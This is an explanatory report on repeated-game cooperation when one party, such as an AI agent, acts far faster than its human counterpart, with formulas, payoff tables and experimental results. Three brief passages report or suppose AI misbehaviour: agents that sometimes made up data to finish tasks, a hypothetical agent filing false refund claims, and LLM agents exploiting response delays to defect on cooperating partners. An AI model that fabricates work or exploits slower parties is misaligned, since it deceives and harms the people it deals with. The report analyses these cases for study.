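# Reciprocity and repeated-game cooperation when one party acts thousands of times faster

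## Repeated games, reciprocity and the meaning of a speed gap

In a repeated game, the same parties face the same choice again and again, and each can base its next move on what the other has done so far. Game theorists use the idea to explain why people keep bargains that no court enforces. A supplier who ships poor goods this month gains a little immediately but loses the customer's orders from next month on. If those orders are worth enough, the supplier ships good products. This kind of reciprocity works only if the customer notices the poor goods and can respond while losing the orders would still hurt the supplier.

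The standard models assume that both parties move at the same time and learn of each other's moves at the same time. This poorly describes a person trading against an algorithm or dealing with an AI agent (a program that uses an AI model to take actions on someone's behalf). The speed gap is the difference between two parties in how quickly they can observe, act and respond. The quicker party is the fast side and the other is the slow side.

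### The bargain in numbers

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or to defect. The running example has these payoffs, which a player earns for each period that the pair of actions lasts:

| A player's own choice | Other side cooperates | Other side defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 6 | −4 |
| Defect | 10 | 0 |

π is the 6 that each player earns from mutual cooperation, and g is the extra 4 that a player gains by defecting on a cooperator. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does, 10 instead of 6 against a cooperator and 0 instead of −4 against a defector. Two players who meet once therefore both defect and earn nothing, although each would have earned 6 if both had cooperated.

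Repetition can change this, provided nobody knows which period is the last. Rasmusen (1992) explains why in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*. If both players know which period is the last, both defect in it because they have no future cooperation to protect. Cooperating in the period before then gains them nothing, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first period. In a game of exactly eight periods, the players therefore defect throughout. Cooperation can survive if each period instead has a one-in-eight chance of being the last. Such a game also lasts eight periods on average, but after seven periods the players still expect eight more.

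Players give later payoffs less weight because the game might end and because they are impatient. The discount factor δ combines both reasons into the weight, between 0 and 1, that a player puts on the next period's payoff relative to this period's. If ρ is the rate of impatience per period and q is the chance that the game ends before the next period, then δ = (1 − q)/(1 + ρ). With 1% impatience and a 4% chance of ending, δ is about 0.95. In calendar time, the discount rate r expresses the same discounting per unit of time, so a period of length Δ has δ = e^(−rΔ).

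Suppose both players now use a trigger strategy: cooperate until the other side defects, then defect from then on. If neither defects, each earns 6 in every period, a stream worth 6/(1 − δ) today. A player who defects takes 10 once and 0 ever after. Cooperation holds if the stream is worth at least as much as the grab:

π/(1 − δ) ≥ π + g, which rearranges to δ ≥ g/(π + g) = 4/10 = 0.4.

At δ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 60 and defecting is worth 10, so neither player defects. At δ = 0.3, cooperating is worth about 8.6, which is less than 10, so both players defect. In Rasmusen's example, π = 7 and g = 1, and his threshold of 0.125 matches the formula.

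This test leaves out the −4 because, as Rasmusen notes, a player who considers defecting alone will never receive it. The victim does, and a slow victim keeps receiving it until it can respond.

Tit-for-tat is a milder strategy: cooperate first, then copy the other side's last move. Rasmusen also describes its weakness, which is that after a single defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting. In the running example, the player who retaliates first earns 10, −4, 10, −4 and so on, worth about 34 at δ = 0.9. Overlooking the offence and returning to mutual cooperation is worth 60, so a patient player would rather not carry out the threat. With these payoffs, retaliating is at least as good as overlooking the offence only if δ is 0.4 or less, but the threat deters defection only if δ is 0.4 or more. A trigger strategy avoids this problem because once each side expects the other to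 defect, defecting (0) is better than cooperating alone (−4).

Trigger strategies can also support less even bargains than 6 each. How uneven they can be depends on each player's minimax value, which is the lowest payoff the others can force on a player who responds as well as possible. That value is 0 here, because a player facing a permanent defector does best by defecting too. The folk theorem states that sufficiently patient players can sustain, as an equilibrium, nearly any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than their minimax value.

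"Nearly any" includes some very unequal arrangements. In one, the players alternate between mutual cooperation and a period in which only one of them, always the same one, defects. The favoured player averages 8 a period and the other averages 1. Both averages are above 0, so the threat of permanent mutual defection can sustain the arrangement. In the running example, the favoured player goes along with it at any δ above about 0.31, while the exploited player must be far more patient, with a δ of at least about 0.86. Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium. Rasmusen sums up what the theorem rules out over any finite stretch of play: "Nothing can be excluded." The folk theorem shows that cooperation is possible between patient players but doesn't guarantee that they will reach it.

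It also rests on assumptions about timing. As Rasmusen states it, the players choose simultaneously and everyone observes the choices. The length of the period alone then determines how often a player can act, how soon the other finds out and how soon the other can respond.

### Five meanings of "faster"

*Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) distinguishes between lowering the interest rate, shortening the time for which players hold their actions fixed, and shortening the delay before information reaches them. These changes all have the same effect when monitoring is perfect, meaning that each player learns exactly what the other did, but their effects differ when monitoring is imperfect. In that model, both partners speed up together. When only one does, five things need to be distinguished.

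A faster party makes more moves in the same period. A seller who reprices every hour makes 168 moves for each one by a rival who reprices weekly. The slower seller is committed to its price until its next move, whether it wants to be or not, and the faster seller can plan around that price. The usual folk theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that players move at the same times.

Faster observation benefits the observer, because the other party has less time to profit from a defection before it is noticed. A fast party that sees everything immediately therefore deters the slow party from defecting, but this does nothing to restrain the fast party itself. Cooperation can still survive when information arrives late. *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2011) extends the folk theorem to players whose information arrives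 after random delays. The players wait to respond until the information has probably reached everyone, which requires patience on both sides.

Responding sooner means taking less time to act after detecting a defection. A company may see on a dashboard within a second that a supplier has broken its terms, and still need a month to find another. The reaction lag τ, the calendar time from one party's defection to the other's response, includes the time to detect and the time to act, so better monitoring alone may barely shorten it. On the fastest exchanges, the response can start before the observation is complete. Deutsche Börse's *Insights into Trading System Dynamics* (2025) describes trading firms that begin sending an order while the market data that prompted it are still arriving. The price and quantity can arrive up to 100 nanoseconds after the start of the data packet. If the early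 part of the packet shows that the news is of no interest, the firm diverts its half-sent order to an address where the exchange discards it.

Revising a strategy means changing the rule that picks the actions, and a player can act quickly without revising its strategy quickly. A pricing program may change a price every minute for a year under one fixed rule, while its human rival acts once a week but rethinks the whole strategy overnight. The program then revises its strategy more slowly than the human, who can learn to predict it. A program that also rewrites its rule between the rival's moves is a much harder partner, because it can detect which breaches go unanswered before the rival has learned anything.

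Counting time in smaller units often doesn't change how patient a party is. A party with a discount rate of 10% a year has a discount factor of about 0.905 per year and 0.9997 per day. The daily factor is higher only because a day is shorter, and both describe the same preferences. The unit does matter when a party applies a fixed discount factor to each of its own steps, however short they are, because taking more steps per day then makes it discount a day's delay more heavily.

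### How large the gaps are

"Thousands of times faster" is an understatement in electronic trading. On Eurex, Deutsche Börse's derivatives exchange, around ten firms react to news in the most active products within 2,830 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), of which the exchange's own equipment accounts for 2,787. In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015), 1,469 adults in New Zealand pressed a button whenever a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. They took 231 milliseconds on average, or 213 after correcting for hardware delays. The trading firms are about 75,000 times faster than the corrected average.

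Pressing a button takes no judgement, so even this comparison understates the human trader's disadvantage. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012) gives about 650 milliseconds as the time a chess grandmaster needs to realise that her king is in checkmate. With that as the human time, the ratio is about 230,000.

For messages, the size of the speed gap depends on which person one has in mind. *Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload* (Kooti, Aiello and colleagues, 2015) reports reply times among 1.3 million pairs of Yahoo Mail users who wrote to each other regularly. Half of the replies came within 47 minutes. The most common reply time was two minutes, but a long tail of late replies raised the mean to 1,157 minutes, or about 19 hours.

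The research group Epoch AI timed how long models take to begin an answer with their reasoning switched off. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol took 1.32 seconds for a prompt of about 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) and 17.43 seconds for one of about 850,000. With the shorter prompt, the model starts to answer about 2,100 times faster than the median email user replies, but only about 90 times faster than someone who replies in two minutes.

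These timings are close to the minimum, because Epoch AI's prompts asked for a single word. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at its low-effort setting took 2.27 seconds to reach the first token of its answer. The quickest version of that model writes 69 tokens a second, so an email of 43 words, the median length in the Yahoo data, would take roughly one second more. A finished reply would therefore take about three seconds, which lowers the ratio to the median person's reply time to around 900. An agent can fairly be called thousands of times faster than someone who checks email between meetings, but that exaggerates the gap with someone sitting at the keyboard.

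"Thousands of times faster" is an even looser description for whole pieces of work. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, gave 16 tasks in areas such as data analysis, writing and design to 48 hired professionals and four AI agent set-ups. The agents finished in 88.3% to 96.6% less time, or about 9 to 29 times as fast. They also did worse work, and sometimes made up data to deliver something plausible.

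Newer models have since replaced the ones those agents ran on. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* covers models current in November 2026. The fastest, GPT-6 Luna at its low setting, averages 0.6 minutes per task on Artificial Analysis' test set. The comparison includes no human times, but a person would have to take ten hours on the same task for the model to be a thousand times faster.

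The ratio between two parties' speeds is a poor guide to how much the gap matters. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) examines races on the London Stock Exchange in which several firms try to be first to trade on an out-of-date price or to cancel it. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). Both firms were extremely fast by human standards, but this tiny difference still decided who got the trade.

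In a bargain, the damage from a breach depends on how much clock time passes before the other side responds. If the payoffs in the running example accrue by the hour, a cooperator facing a defector is down about 3 after 47 minutes and about 77 after 19 hours. Kooti and colleagues also found that people answer more slowly at night and at weekends, so a fast side that can choose when to breach may have much longer than the median lag before the other side reacts.

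## How long the fast side can defect before the slow side answers

A defector gains only until the other side responds. In the running example, it earns 10 instead of 6 during the reaction lag τ, and then 0 forever if the other side plays a trigger strategy. Whether defecting is worthwhile depends on the length of the lag and the defector's patience.

### The longest lag that still deters

Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce give the condition for two partners who monitor each other perfectly. It is the familiar threshold for the discount factor, rewritten in calendar time. Cooperating forever pays a flow of π, which is worth π/r today. Defecting pays π + g until the other side responds and nothing afterwards, which is worth (π + g)(1 − e^(−rτ))/r. Cooperating is the better choice if

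rτ < ln(1 + π/g).

With π = 6 and g = 4, the right-hand side is ln 2.5, or 0.916, so a party that discounts at 10% a year will keep the bargain as long as the other side responds within about 9.2 years. The limit is this long because lasting cooperation is worth 60 if the payoffs accrue by the year, while defecting brings in only 4 a year more than cooperating. Defection has to go on for most of a decade before it makes up for the cooperation that the defector then loses.

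The partners in that model share one lag. A fast side and a slow side have one each, so the condition has to hold twice. The two-lag version is a derivation from the published condition, not a published result:

- The fast side cooperates if r_F × τ_S < ln(1 + π/g), where r_F is the fast side's discount rate and τ_S is the slow side's lag.
- The slow side cooperates if r_S × τ_F < ln(1 + π/g), where r_S is the slow side's discount rate and τ_F is the fast side's lag.

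Each party's temptation to defect depends on how long the other takes to respond. When the fast side responds in milliseconds, the slow side's condition for cooperating holds at practically any discount rate, so only the fast side's condition is in doubt. Neither condition depends on the ratio between the two speeds. If a manager needs a week to notice a breach and respond, the fast side's calculation is the same whether its own software responds in a second or a microsecond.

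A weekly review passes this test easily. A week is 0.0192 years, so at 10% a year rτ is 0.0019, and the threshold is nearly 480 times as large. By defecting for a week, the fast side gains about 0.08 and loses future earnings worth almost 60.

Short relationships are more fragile because r includes the chance that the relationship ends. If that chance is the only reason for discounting, r equals one divided by the relationship's expected remaining length, and the slow side must respond within 0.916 of that length to deter a breach. At the previous section's median email reply time of 47 minutes, both sides must expect the relationship to last at least another 51 minutes. At the mean reply time of 19 hours, they must expect it to last about another 21 hours.

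Even if the slow side can respond soon enough to deter a calculating opponent, a bug or misjudgement could still lead the fast side to defect and ruin the slow side before it responds.

*Delayed Perfect Monitoring in Repeated Games* (Kinateder, 2009) studies players who see each other's actions perfectly but late, with delays that can differ between pairs and in each direction. The folk theorem still holds if the players are patient enough. In one example, three players each earn 3 a period when all cooperate. A lone defector earns 4 at first, then 2 while only one of the others has responded, and 1 once everyone defects. Players 1 and 3 both see player 2's moves at once, but see each other's moves one period late. Player 2 cooperates if its discount factor is at least 1/3, while players 1 and 3 need at least 0.414. As in the two-lag condition, a player needs more patience if the others take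 longer to all see its defection.

In Kinateder's example, the threshold never exceeds 1/2, however long the delay, because someone always sees the defection immediately and cuts the defector's payoff from 4 to 2. With only two parties, there is no third player to do this. If the response in the running example comes d periods after the defection, the threshold is 0.4^(1/d), which is 0.4 for one period, 0.91 for ten and 0.99 for a hundred. All of Kinateder's players also move once a period, so the theorem covers late observation but not a player who acts more often than the others.

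### When defecting pays faster than cooperating

So far we have assumed that a defector earns only 4 extra per unit of time, however fast it can act. This fits a supplier that ships one crate a week, because faster software doesn't give it more crates to cheat on. But an AI agent that sends refund claims to a shop's automated system can gain more by acting faster, since it might file a thousand false claims in the time an honest customer takes to make one purchase.

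Let k be the exploitation multiplier, meaning how many times faster the fast side collects the gain from defecting than the basic payoffs allow. Until the slow side responds, the defector's flow is then π + kg. The same comparison as before gives

rτ < ln(1 + π/(kg)).

This too is a derivation and not a published result. In the running example, with the fast side discounting at 10% a year, it gives these limits:

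| Exploitation multiplier k | Longest lag that still deters |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2 years |
| 10 | 1.4 years |
| 100 | 54 days |
| 1,000 | 5.5 days |
| 10,000 | 13 hours |
| 100,000 | 1.3 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 8 minutes |

At k = 1,000 the threshold for rτ has fallen from 0.916 to 0.0015, and the longest lag that still deters defection is about 5.5 days. A weekly review stops deterring at a k of about 780. Once k is large, the longest permitted lag is close to π/(rkg), so multiplying k by ten cuts it to about a tenth. Deterrence fails when the fast side can take the value of the whole future relationship before anyone responds. At k = 1,000, that value is about 60, which the defector can take in 5.5 days.

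A short relationship makes this much worse. If the parties expect to deal with each other for one more month, r is about 12 a year, and at k = 1,000 the slow side has to respond within just over an hour.

The multiplier k can be much smaller than the speed gap. An agent a million times faster than its human partner still has k = 1 if there is only one thing to steal each week. If the agent's speed also multiplied the gains from cooperation by k, then k would cancel out of the formula. It doesn't cancel because cooperation often moves at the slow side's pace, since the slow side has to do something such as approve a design or use the goods, while the fast side can take money from an account left open without waiting for its partner. So although the ratio of speeds drops out of the reaction lags, it can still enter the formula through k, to the extent that the fast side can exploit its partner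 without the partner's help.

The formula also assumes that the fast side keeps taking at the same rate throughout the lag. In practice, the account empties or the stock runs out, and limiting how much the fast side can take between reviews can have the same effect as shortening the lag.

### What theory predicts when both sides respond almost at once

These conditions apply to relationships with no known end. In many laboratory games the players know when play will stop, and theorists disagree about what should happen in such games if players can react very quickly.

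The standard approach divides the game into steps as long as the players' minimum reaction time. Cooperation then unravels backwards from the last step, as in any game with a known end. This approach predicts no cooperation at all, however short the steps are.

Simon and Stinchcombe (1989), in *Extensive Form Games in Continuous Time*, treat continuous time as a series of steps with "a grid that is infinitely fine". Working backwards from the end then fails because there is no last step to start from. For games like the prisoner's dilemma, they find that cooperation throughout is the only outcome left once players discard strategies that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse.

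In the working paper *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time*, Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2011) explain the intuition for cooperation when each player can switch only a limited number of times. If both players are defecting and have switches to spare, either can try cooperating at almost no risk, because it can switch back at once if the other doesn't follow. Once both are cooperating, a player gains almost nothing by defecting, because the other follows at once.

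*Continuous Time Repeated Games* (Bergin and Macleod, 1993) reaches a much looser conclusion. A player who changes action must keep to the new one for a short time, which the model then shrinks towards zero. The gain from a defection shrinks with it, so cooperation can last even when everyone knows when the game will end. But any other outcome that gives each player at least the payoff from mutual defection is also an equilibrium.

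In both theories, the two players' reaction lags shrink together. With a speed gap, only the fast side's lag is close to zero, so the arguments for cooperation in continuous time explain only why the slow side would cooperate.

### Sixty-second games between people

Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, tested these predictions with undergraduates in Santa Cruz, California. Anonymous pairs played a prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds and then changed partners, usually for a total of 32 games. Mutual cooperation paid 10 and cooperating with a defector paid 0. The payoff x for defecting on a cooperator was 14 or 18, and the payoff y for mutual defection was 4 or 8, which made four versions of the game.

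Each pair played one-minute games under one of three timing rules. In continuous games, players could switch actions at any time and saw the other's action within 50 milliseconds. In eight-step games, they learned the other's choice only at the end of each 7.5-second step. In one-shot games, they learned it only at the end of the minute. The money at stake was the same under all three rules.

People cooperated far more when they could respond quickly. Across all four versions, the median rate of mutual cooperation was 89% in continuous games, 25% in eight-step games and zero in one-shot games. The initial actions in the continuous games were random, and pairs that didn't start out cooperating took a median of 2.89 seconds to reach mutual cooperation. They usually kept cooperating until the last few seconds. When one player defected, the other typically followed within 0.62 seconds.

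Friedman and Oprea explain why cooperation didn't unravel from the end by building on work by the economist Roy Radner and assuming that players accept slightly less than the best possible payoff. If the whole game lasts 1 unit of time, a player who plans to cooperate to the end and defects only in response loses at most (x + y − 10)τ compared with someone who knew exactly when the partner would defect. With x = 18, y = 4 and a lag τ of 0.01 (about 0.6 seconds), the loss is 0.12 points out of a possible 10. A player who defects far too early loses much more, because they earn y instead of 10 for most of the remaining time.

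From this they derive a prediction for the cooperation rate. Each player picks a moment to stop cooperating, and no one does so earlier than 2xτ/(10 − y) before the end. If the players' stopping times are spread evenly over that final stretch, cooperation ends at the earlier of two random draws, and the median share of the game spent cooperating is

1 − √2 · xτ/(10 − y).

The square root applies only to the 2, so predicted cooperation falls linearly as the lag grows. The table compares the predictions with the observed medians, in per cent.

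| x, y | Continuous, predicted | Continuous, observed | Eight steps, predicted | Eight steps, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 4 | 96.7 | 93.1 | 58.8 | 75.0 |
| 18, 4 | 95.8 | 89.0 | 47.0 | 50.0 |
| 14, 8 | 90.1 | 90.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 18, 8 | 87.3 | 81.1 | 0 | 0 |

The model fits these results well, except for one clear miss in the eight-step game with the easiest payoffs. But Friedman and Oprea had already seen the results when they built the model, so they ran new sessions to test it. Each player played games of 2, 4, 8, 15, 30 and 60 steps, all with x = 18 and y = 4. The model predicts that each additional 1% of the game that a player must wait before responding lowers cooperation by about 4.2 percentage points. Cooperation did not develop with two or four steps, rose almost linearly as the steps grew shorter, and nearly reached the level of the continuous games when steps lasted one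 second.

Calford and Oprea (2017), in *Continuity, Inertia, and Strategic Uncertainty*, found a similarly gradual effect in a different game, in which players choose when to act. When they designed the game so that human reaction time didn't matter, players behaved very differently than in a version played in steps. When they put the lag back, the longer it was, the closer behaviour came to that of the stepped game. Standard theory predicts that in some of their settings even a small lag should have returned behaviour fully to that of the stepped game. The result suggests that cutting the reaction lag is useful to someone who oversees a faster party, even if it can't reach zero.

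Friedman and Oprea assume that both players have the same lag, but their bound can be split into two parts for players with different lags. This split is again a derivation, not their result. Until a player responds to a defection, it earns 0 instead of y, so it loses y times its own lag. By not defecting first, it also misses an extra x − 10 for as long as the other side would have taken to respond, so it loses (x − 10) times the other side's lag. If the fast side's lag is practically zero and the slow side's is τ_S, the fast side loses at most (x − 10)τ_S by cooperating to the end, and the slow side loses at most yτ_S. The slow side's loss comes from its own slow response, since it gains practically nothing by defecting first.

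With x = 18, y = 4 and a human lag of 0.01, those losses are 0.08 and 0.04 points. Both are below the 0.12 that two humans face. On this reasoning, replacing one player with a machine wouldn't by itself cause cooperation to break down in a 60-second game, because people already respond quickly enough.

That holds only if the machine defects once and for good, as the model assumes, but a few of the students played differently. About 13 seconds into the game, one player defected for a moment and returned to cooperation before her partner reacted, which earned her a fraction of a penny. She did it many more times between seconds 22 and 28, until her partner defected and she stopped. Friedman and Oprea call this "blitzing" and regard it mostly as a cheap way to relieve boredom. A machine could do it on purpose and keep every defection shorter than a human's reaction time. The human would then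 gain nothing by watching the machine's current action, and could deter it only by responding to a record of its past actions.

### Fixed and random endings

Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2015) tested whether people play differently when they know when the game will end. Their 240 participants in Bologna, Italy, could change their action about six times a second. Each second, a player earned 1 for mutual cooperation, 2 for defecting on a cooperator and nothing for mutual defection, and lost 2 for cooperating with a defector. Each person played 23 games, always with a new partner. Some games lasted exactly 20 or 60 seconds, while others ended at random after an average of 20 or 60 seconds.

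When people play in separate rounds, they usually cooperate more if the ending is random, because no one can plan to defect in the last round. In the 60-second games, the type of ending made no significant difference, with a median cooperation rate of 84% for fixed endings and 85% for random ones. In the 20-second games, the usual pattern was reversed, with a median of 79% for fixed endings and 47% for random ones.

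The reaction-lag condition can't explain that 47%, because fast enough responses only make cooperation possible. With these payoffs, the threshold is ln 2, or 0.693. A game that ends at random after 20 seconds on average has a discount rate of one twentieth per second, so players could have taken nearly 14 seconds to respond and still deterred defection. Players who started by cooperating with a defector actually switched to defection after 1.6 seconds on average.

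Bigoni and colleagues trace the difference to how people learned. Players in every version moved from constant defection towards cooperating with those who cooperated, but most slowly in the short games with random endings. Some of those games ended almost at once, before the victim of a defection could respond, so defecting sometimes looked like a good idea. The researchers estimate that a constant defector who met a conditional cooperator earned 0.48 per second in these games, compared with 0.14 in the 20-second games with a fixed end. Two cooperators earned 1 each.

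To separate the effect of short games from the effect of surprise, the researchers repeated the short random games with the same durations but announced each one in advance. Mean cooperation rose from 52% to 57%, and the share of players who began by cooperating rose from 66% to 78%. Surprise reduced cooperation more than the varying lengths did. This gives a slow side reason to worry about a partner that can leave without notice, even when the relationship lasts long enough on average for the threat of retaliation to work.

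The games with a known end had a final burst of defection, which Simon and Stinchcombe's theory doesn't predict. But it came later as people gained experience, whereas in games played in rounds, experience usually makes people defect earlier. In the 60-second games, cooperation broke down about 18 seconds before the end in the first six games and 7 seconds before it in the last five. Bergin and Macleod's theory is compatible with this pattern, but also with nearly every other pattern.

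People may not cooperate even when the condition holds. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, ran continuous games that ended at random after 60 seconds on average, in groups of two, three, four, six and nine. They set the payoffs so that cooperation required the same minimum patience in every group size, but larger groups still cooperated less. The researchers attribute this to players being less sure that everyone else would cooperate. Letting players choose any level between full cooperation and full defection also strongly reduced cooperation, even though small steps might seem a safer way to start.

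### Delays between AI agents

The experiments with people relied on human reaction times or on steps of several seconds. *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata, 2026) instead imposed delays on pairs of AI agents that ran on GPT-5-mini or Claude Sonnet 4, both now older models. The agents played a prisoner's dilemma for 60 simulated seconds, choosing every second. A new choice took effect and became visible to the other agent only after a delay of 0 to 20 seconds. The prompt told the agents about the delay and asked them to maximise their own reward, but didn't suggest exploiting the delay.

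The agents exploited the delay anyway. When it was 5 or 10 seconds, mutual cooperation fell substantially and the agents defected more often on a cooperating partner. When no response came, one agent concluded that its partner was patient and wanted to keep cooperating, and then defected. In the condition derived by Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, a player is tempted to defect when it understands that a long lag will delay punishment. This agent seems instead to have mistaken a late response for a forgiving one.

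Cooperation partly recovered at delays of 15 and 20 seconds, which a straight-line relationship like Friedman and Oprea's would not predict. Nishimoto and colleagues attribute the recovery to the agents' habit of retaliating and then quickly making up. One defection set off a chain of others at moderate delays, but such chains formed less often at long delays. A simple simulation produced the same U-shaped curve. Its agents mostly copied their partner's last move and otherwise defected more often the longer the delay.

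The length of the game may also have contributed. If each response takes 20 seconds, a 60-second game allows only two or three, so chains of retaliation have little time to form. A longer game might show no recovery. The evidence is also thin, because each model played only ten games per delay, all with a single personality profile that made the agents highly agreeable.

Nishimoto and colleagues gave both agents in each pair the same delay. Friedman and Oprea, Bigoni and colleagues, and Martínez-Martínez and Normann also gave all players in a game the same timing rules, so none of these experiments tests the two-lag condition. The test would be easy to run because Nishimoto and colleagues' model has a separate delay setting for each agent. If the condition is right, slowing down only one agent should make its partner defect more but should not make the slowed agent more tempted to defect.

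## Discounting when the two sides count time differently

The reaction-lag condition measures each party's patience in calendar time. That suits a company that discounts next year's profits by 10%, however fast its software runs. An agent may instead apply a fixed discount factor to each of its own steps. Reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding its actions, usually defines the program's goal this way. *Interactive Benchmarks* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines the goal in the games it uses to test language models as the sum of all rewards, with an optional discount factor for every round.

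### An agent that discounts by the step

Suppose the fast agent applies a discount factor δ to each step and takes N steps before the slow side can respond. The agent then gives that response a weight of δ^N. If the payoffs in the running example accrue at every step, the same comparison as before, between cooperating forever and defecting until the slow side responds, shows that the agent cooperates if

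δ^N ≥ g/(π + g) = 0.4.

This is the ordinary trigger-strategy threshold, applied to a response that arrives N periods late. Applying it to an agent that moves N times for each move its partner makes is this report's own derivation, not a published result.

Even a discount factor of 0.9999 per step makes a party impatient if it takes one step a second. It gives a response that comes after an hour a weight of 0.70, and one that comes after a day a weight of less than 0.0002. Cooperation fails once the weight falls below 0.4, which happens when the slow side takes more than about 9,160 steps, or 2.5 hours, to respond. By comparison, a party that discounts at 10% a year would give a response that comes after a day a weight of 0.9997.

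Running the same agent faster makes it less patient in calendar time:

| Steps per second | Longest lag that still deters, at 0.9999 per step |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 hours |
| 10 | 15 minutes |
| 100 | 92 seconds |
| 1,000 | 9 seconds |

For a party that discounts at 10% a year, the limit stays at 9.2 years in every row. The speed of an agent that discounts by the step therefore matters, even if the agent can't steal any faster than a slow one. An operator who moves the agent to hardware ten times as fast would have to raise its discount factor from 0.9999 to 0.99999 to keep its patience the same. Matching 10% a year at one step a second would take a discount factor of about 0.9999999968.

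An agent can be in this position without any built-in impatience, because the discount factor also includes the chance that the relationship ends. If an agent's session has a one-in-10,000 chance of closing after each step, it lasts 10,000 steps on average, or about 2.8 hours at one step a second. The slow side again has about 2.5 hours to respond. The operator may still lose business when the next session begins, but this deters the agent only if its goal covers what happens after its session closes.

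### Trading early payoffs for later ones

A difference in patience also gives the parties something to trade. Suppose mutual cooperation yields a total of 12 at each of two dates, and the parties can divide each total as they like. The fast side weights the second date at 0.5 and the slow side at 0.9.

| Division | Fast side receives | Worth to fast side | Slow side receives | Worth to slow side |
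|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 6, then 6 | 9 | 6, then 6 | 11.4 |
| Traded | 10, then 0 | 10 | 2, then 12 | 12.8 |

When two players discount the future at different rates, both can gain from a trade in which the less patient player gets more early and the more patient player gets more later, even though the total at each date is the same. Lehrer and Pauzner (1999), in *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences*, prove a folk theorem for two such players. These trades usually let the players reach pairs of payoffs that no mixture of single-round outcomes could give them. But many of the trades can't be part of an equilibrium however patient both players are, even if each player starts out expecting more than their minimax value.

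The running example shows why. Suppose the fast side defects while the slow side cooperates in the first period, and the roles reverse in every period after that. With discount factors of 0.2 for the fast side and 0.9 for the slow side, their discounted average payoffs are 7.2 and 8.6, both above the 6 from mutual cooperation. But from the second period on, the fast side gets −4 per period and could get 0 by defecting. It will abandon the deal after the first period, so the slow side has no reason to start. If both sides become more patient and lengthen the first phase to match, the second phase is just as unattractive to the fast side when it arrives.

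Dasgupta and Ghosh (2019) show in *Repeated Games Without Public Randomization* that the gap between possible and sustainable payoffs can be large. If the players' patience differs enough, both can average nearly the best payoff that each could get in a single round, which would be almost 10 each in the running example. An equilibrium also requires that, at every date, each player's remaining payoffs are worth at least their minimax value.

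The parties could meet this requirement by leaving the fast side a small share in the later periods, say 1 of the 12. That still weakens deterrence, because the fast side has less to lose. If it earns v per step by cooperating and could take 10 per step by defecting until the slow side responds, it cooperates only if δ^N ≥ 1 − v/10. Cutting v from 6 to 1 raises the threshold from 0.4 to 0.9. For the agent with a factor of 0.9999 at one step a second, the longest response lag that sustains cooperation falls from 2.5 hours to about 18 minutes. Paying the impatient side early is efficient, but the slow side must watch more closely afterwards.

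These results assume that each player sees exactly what the other did. Sugaya (2015), in *Characterizing the limit set of perfect and public equilibrium payoffs*, extends the folk theorem to players who have different discount factors and see only a noisy public signal, such as a market price. The signal must indicate which of two players is more likely to have defected. The players can then shift future payoffs from the likely culprit to the other, instead of punishing both and losing the gains from cooperation. The signal must also show whether a player is carrying out a required punishment. The folk theorem needs the same conditions when players are equally patient, so unequal patience doesn't require better monitoring.

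Sugaya's result covers the case where both players become almost perfectly patient while the ratio of their discount rates stays fixed. It gives no reason to expect cooperation from an agent that gives tomorrow's response a weight of 0.0002. The model also assumes that each player moves once per period.

### Whether people find these trades

Agranov, Kim and Yariv (2023), in *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences*, had 204 participants at Princeton play a game in pairs. In each round, the players could coordinate on an outcome that gave one of them 6 points and the other 1, or on the reverse. If they failed to coordinate, both got nothing.

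The researchers created different levels of patience by giving each player a separate chance that the next round would still count for them. A 30% chance gives a player the same incentives as a discount factor of 0.3. The players went on in blocks of 12 rounds and learned only at the end of a block whether their own rounds had stopped counting. Each pair could chat before the game began. Everyone played ten games with changing partners, and these are the results for the last five:

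| The two players' chances of continuing | Pairs that took turns | Pairs that traded over time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 90% | 91% | 0% |
| 30% and 30% | 53% | 19% |
| 40% and 30% | 39% | 22% |
| 90% and 30% | 1% | 93% |

When patience differed widely, the impatient player usually received the 6 for the first two or three rounds and the patient player received it from then on. This was better for both than taking turns. If they switch after two rounds, the impatient player can expect 7.9 points instead of 6.9, and the patient player can expect 50.5 instead of 33.7.

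Even a small difference in patience helped the players agree, because it settled who should go first. When both players had a 30% chance of continuing, 10% of their conversations ended without an agreement, compared with fewer than 1% when one player's chance was 40%.

The experiment shows that people can find such a trade, but it hardly tests whether they can enforce one. An impatient player who refuses to switch earns 0 instead of 1, so she gains by keeping the agreement even without a threat, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma she would gain by breaking it. There is also only a 9% chance that her points still count by the third round.

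### When one side hardly values the future at all

A step-discounting agent that has to wait a day for a response is close to a player who cares only about the current period. Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin studied this limiting case in *Repeated Games with Long-Run and Short-Run Players* (1990). Their short-run players each take part once, knowing what happened before they arrived. The patient players can still sustain a wide range of outcomes, but only ones in which each short-run player does what is best for itself in that period.

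This rules out cooperation in the running example. A short-sighted player always defects, and the other player, however patient, can do no better than defect too.

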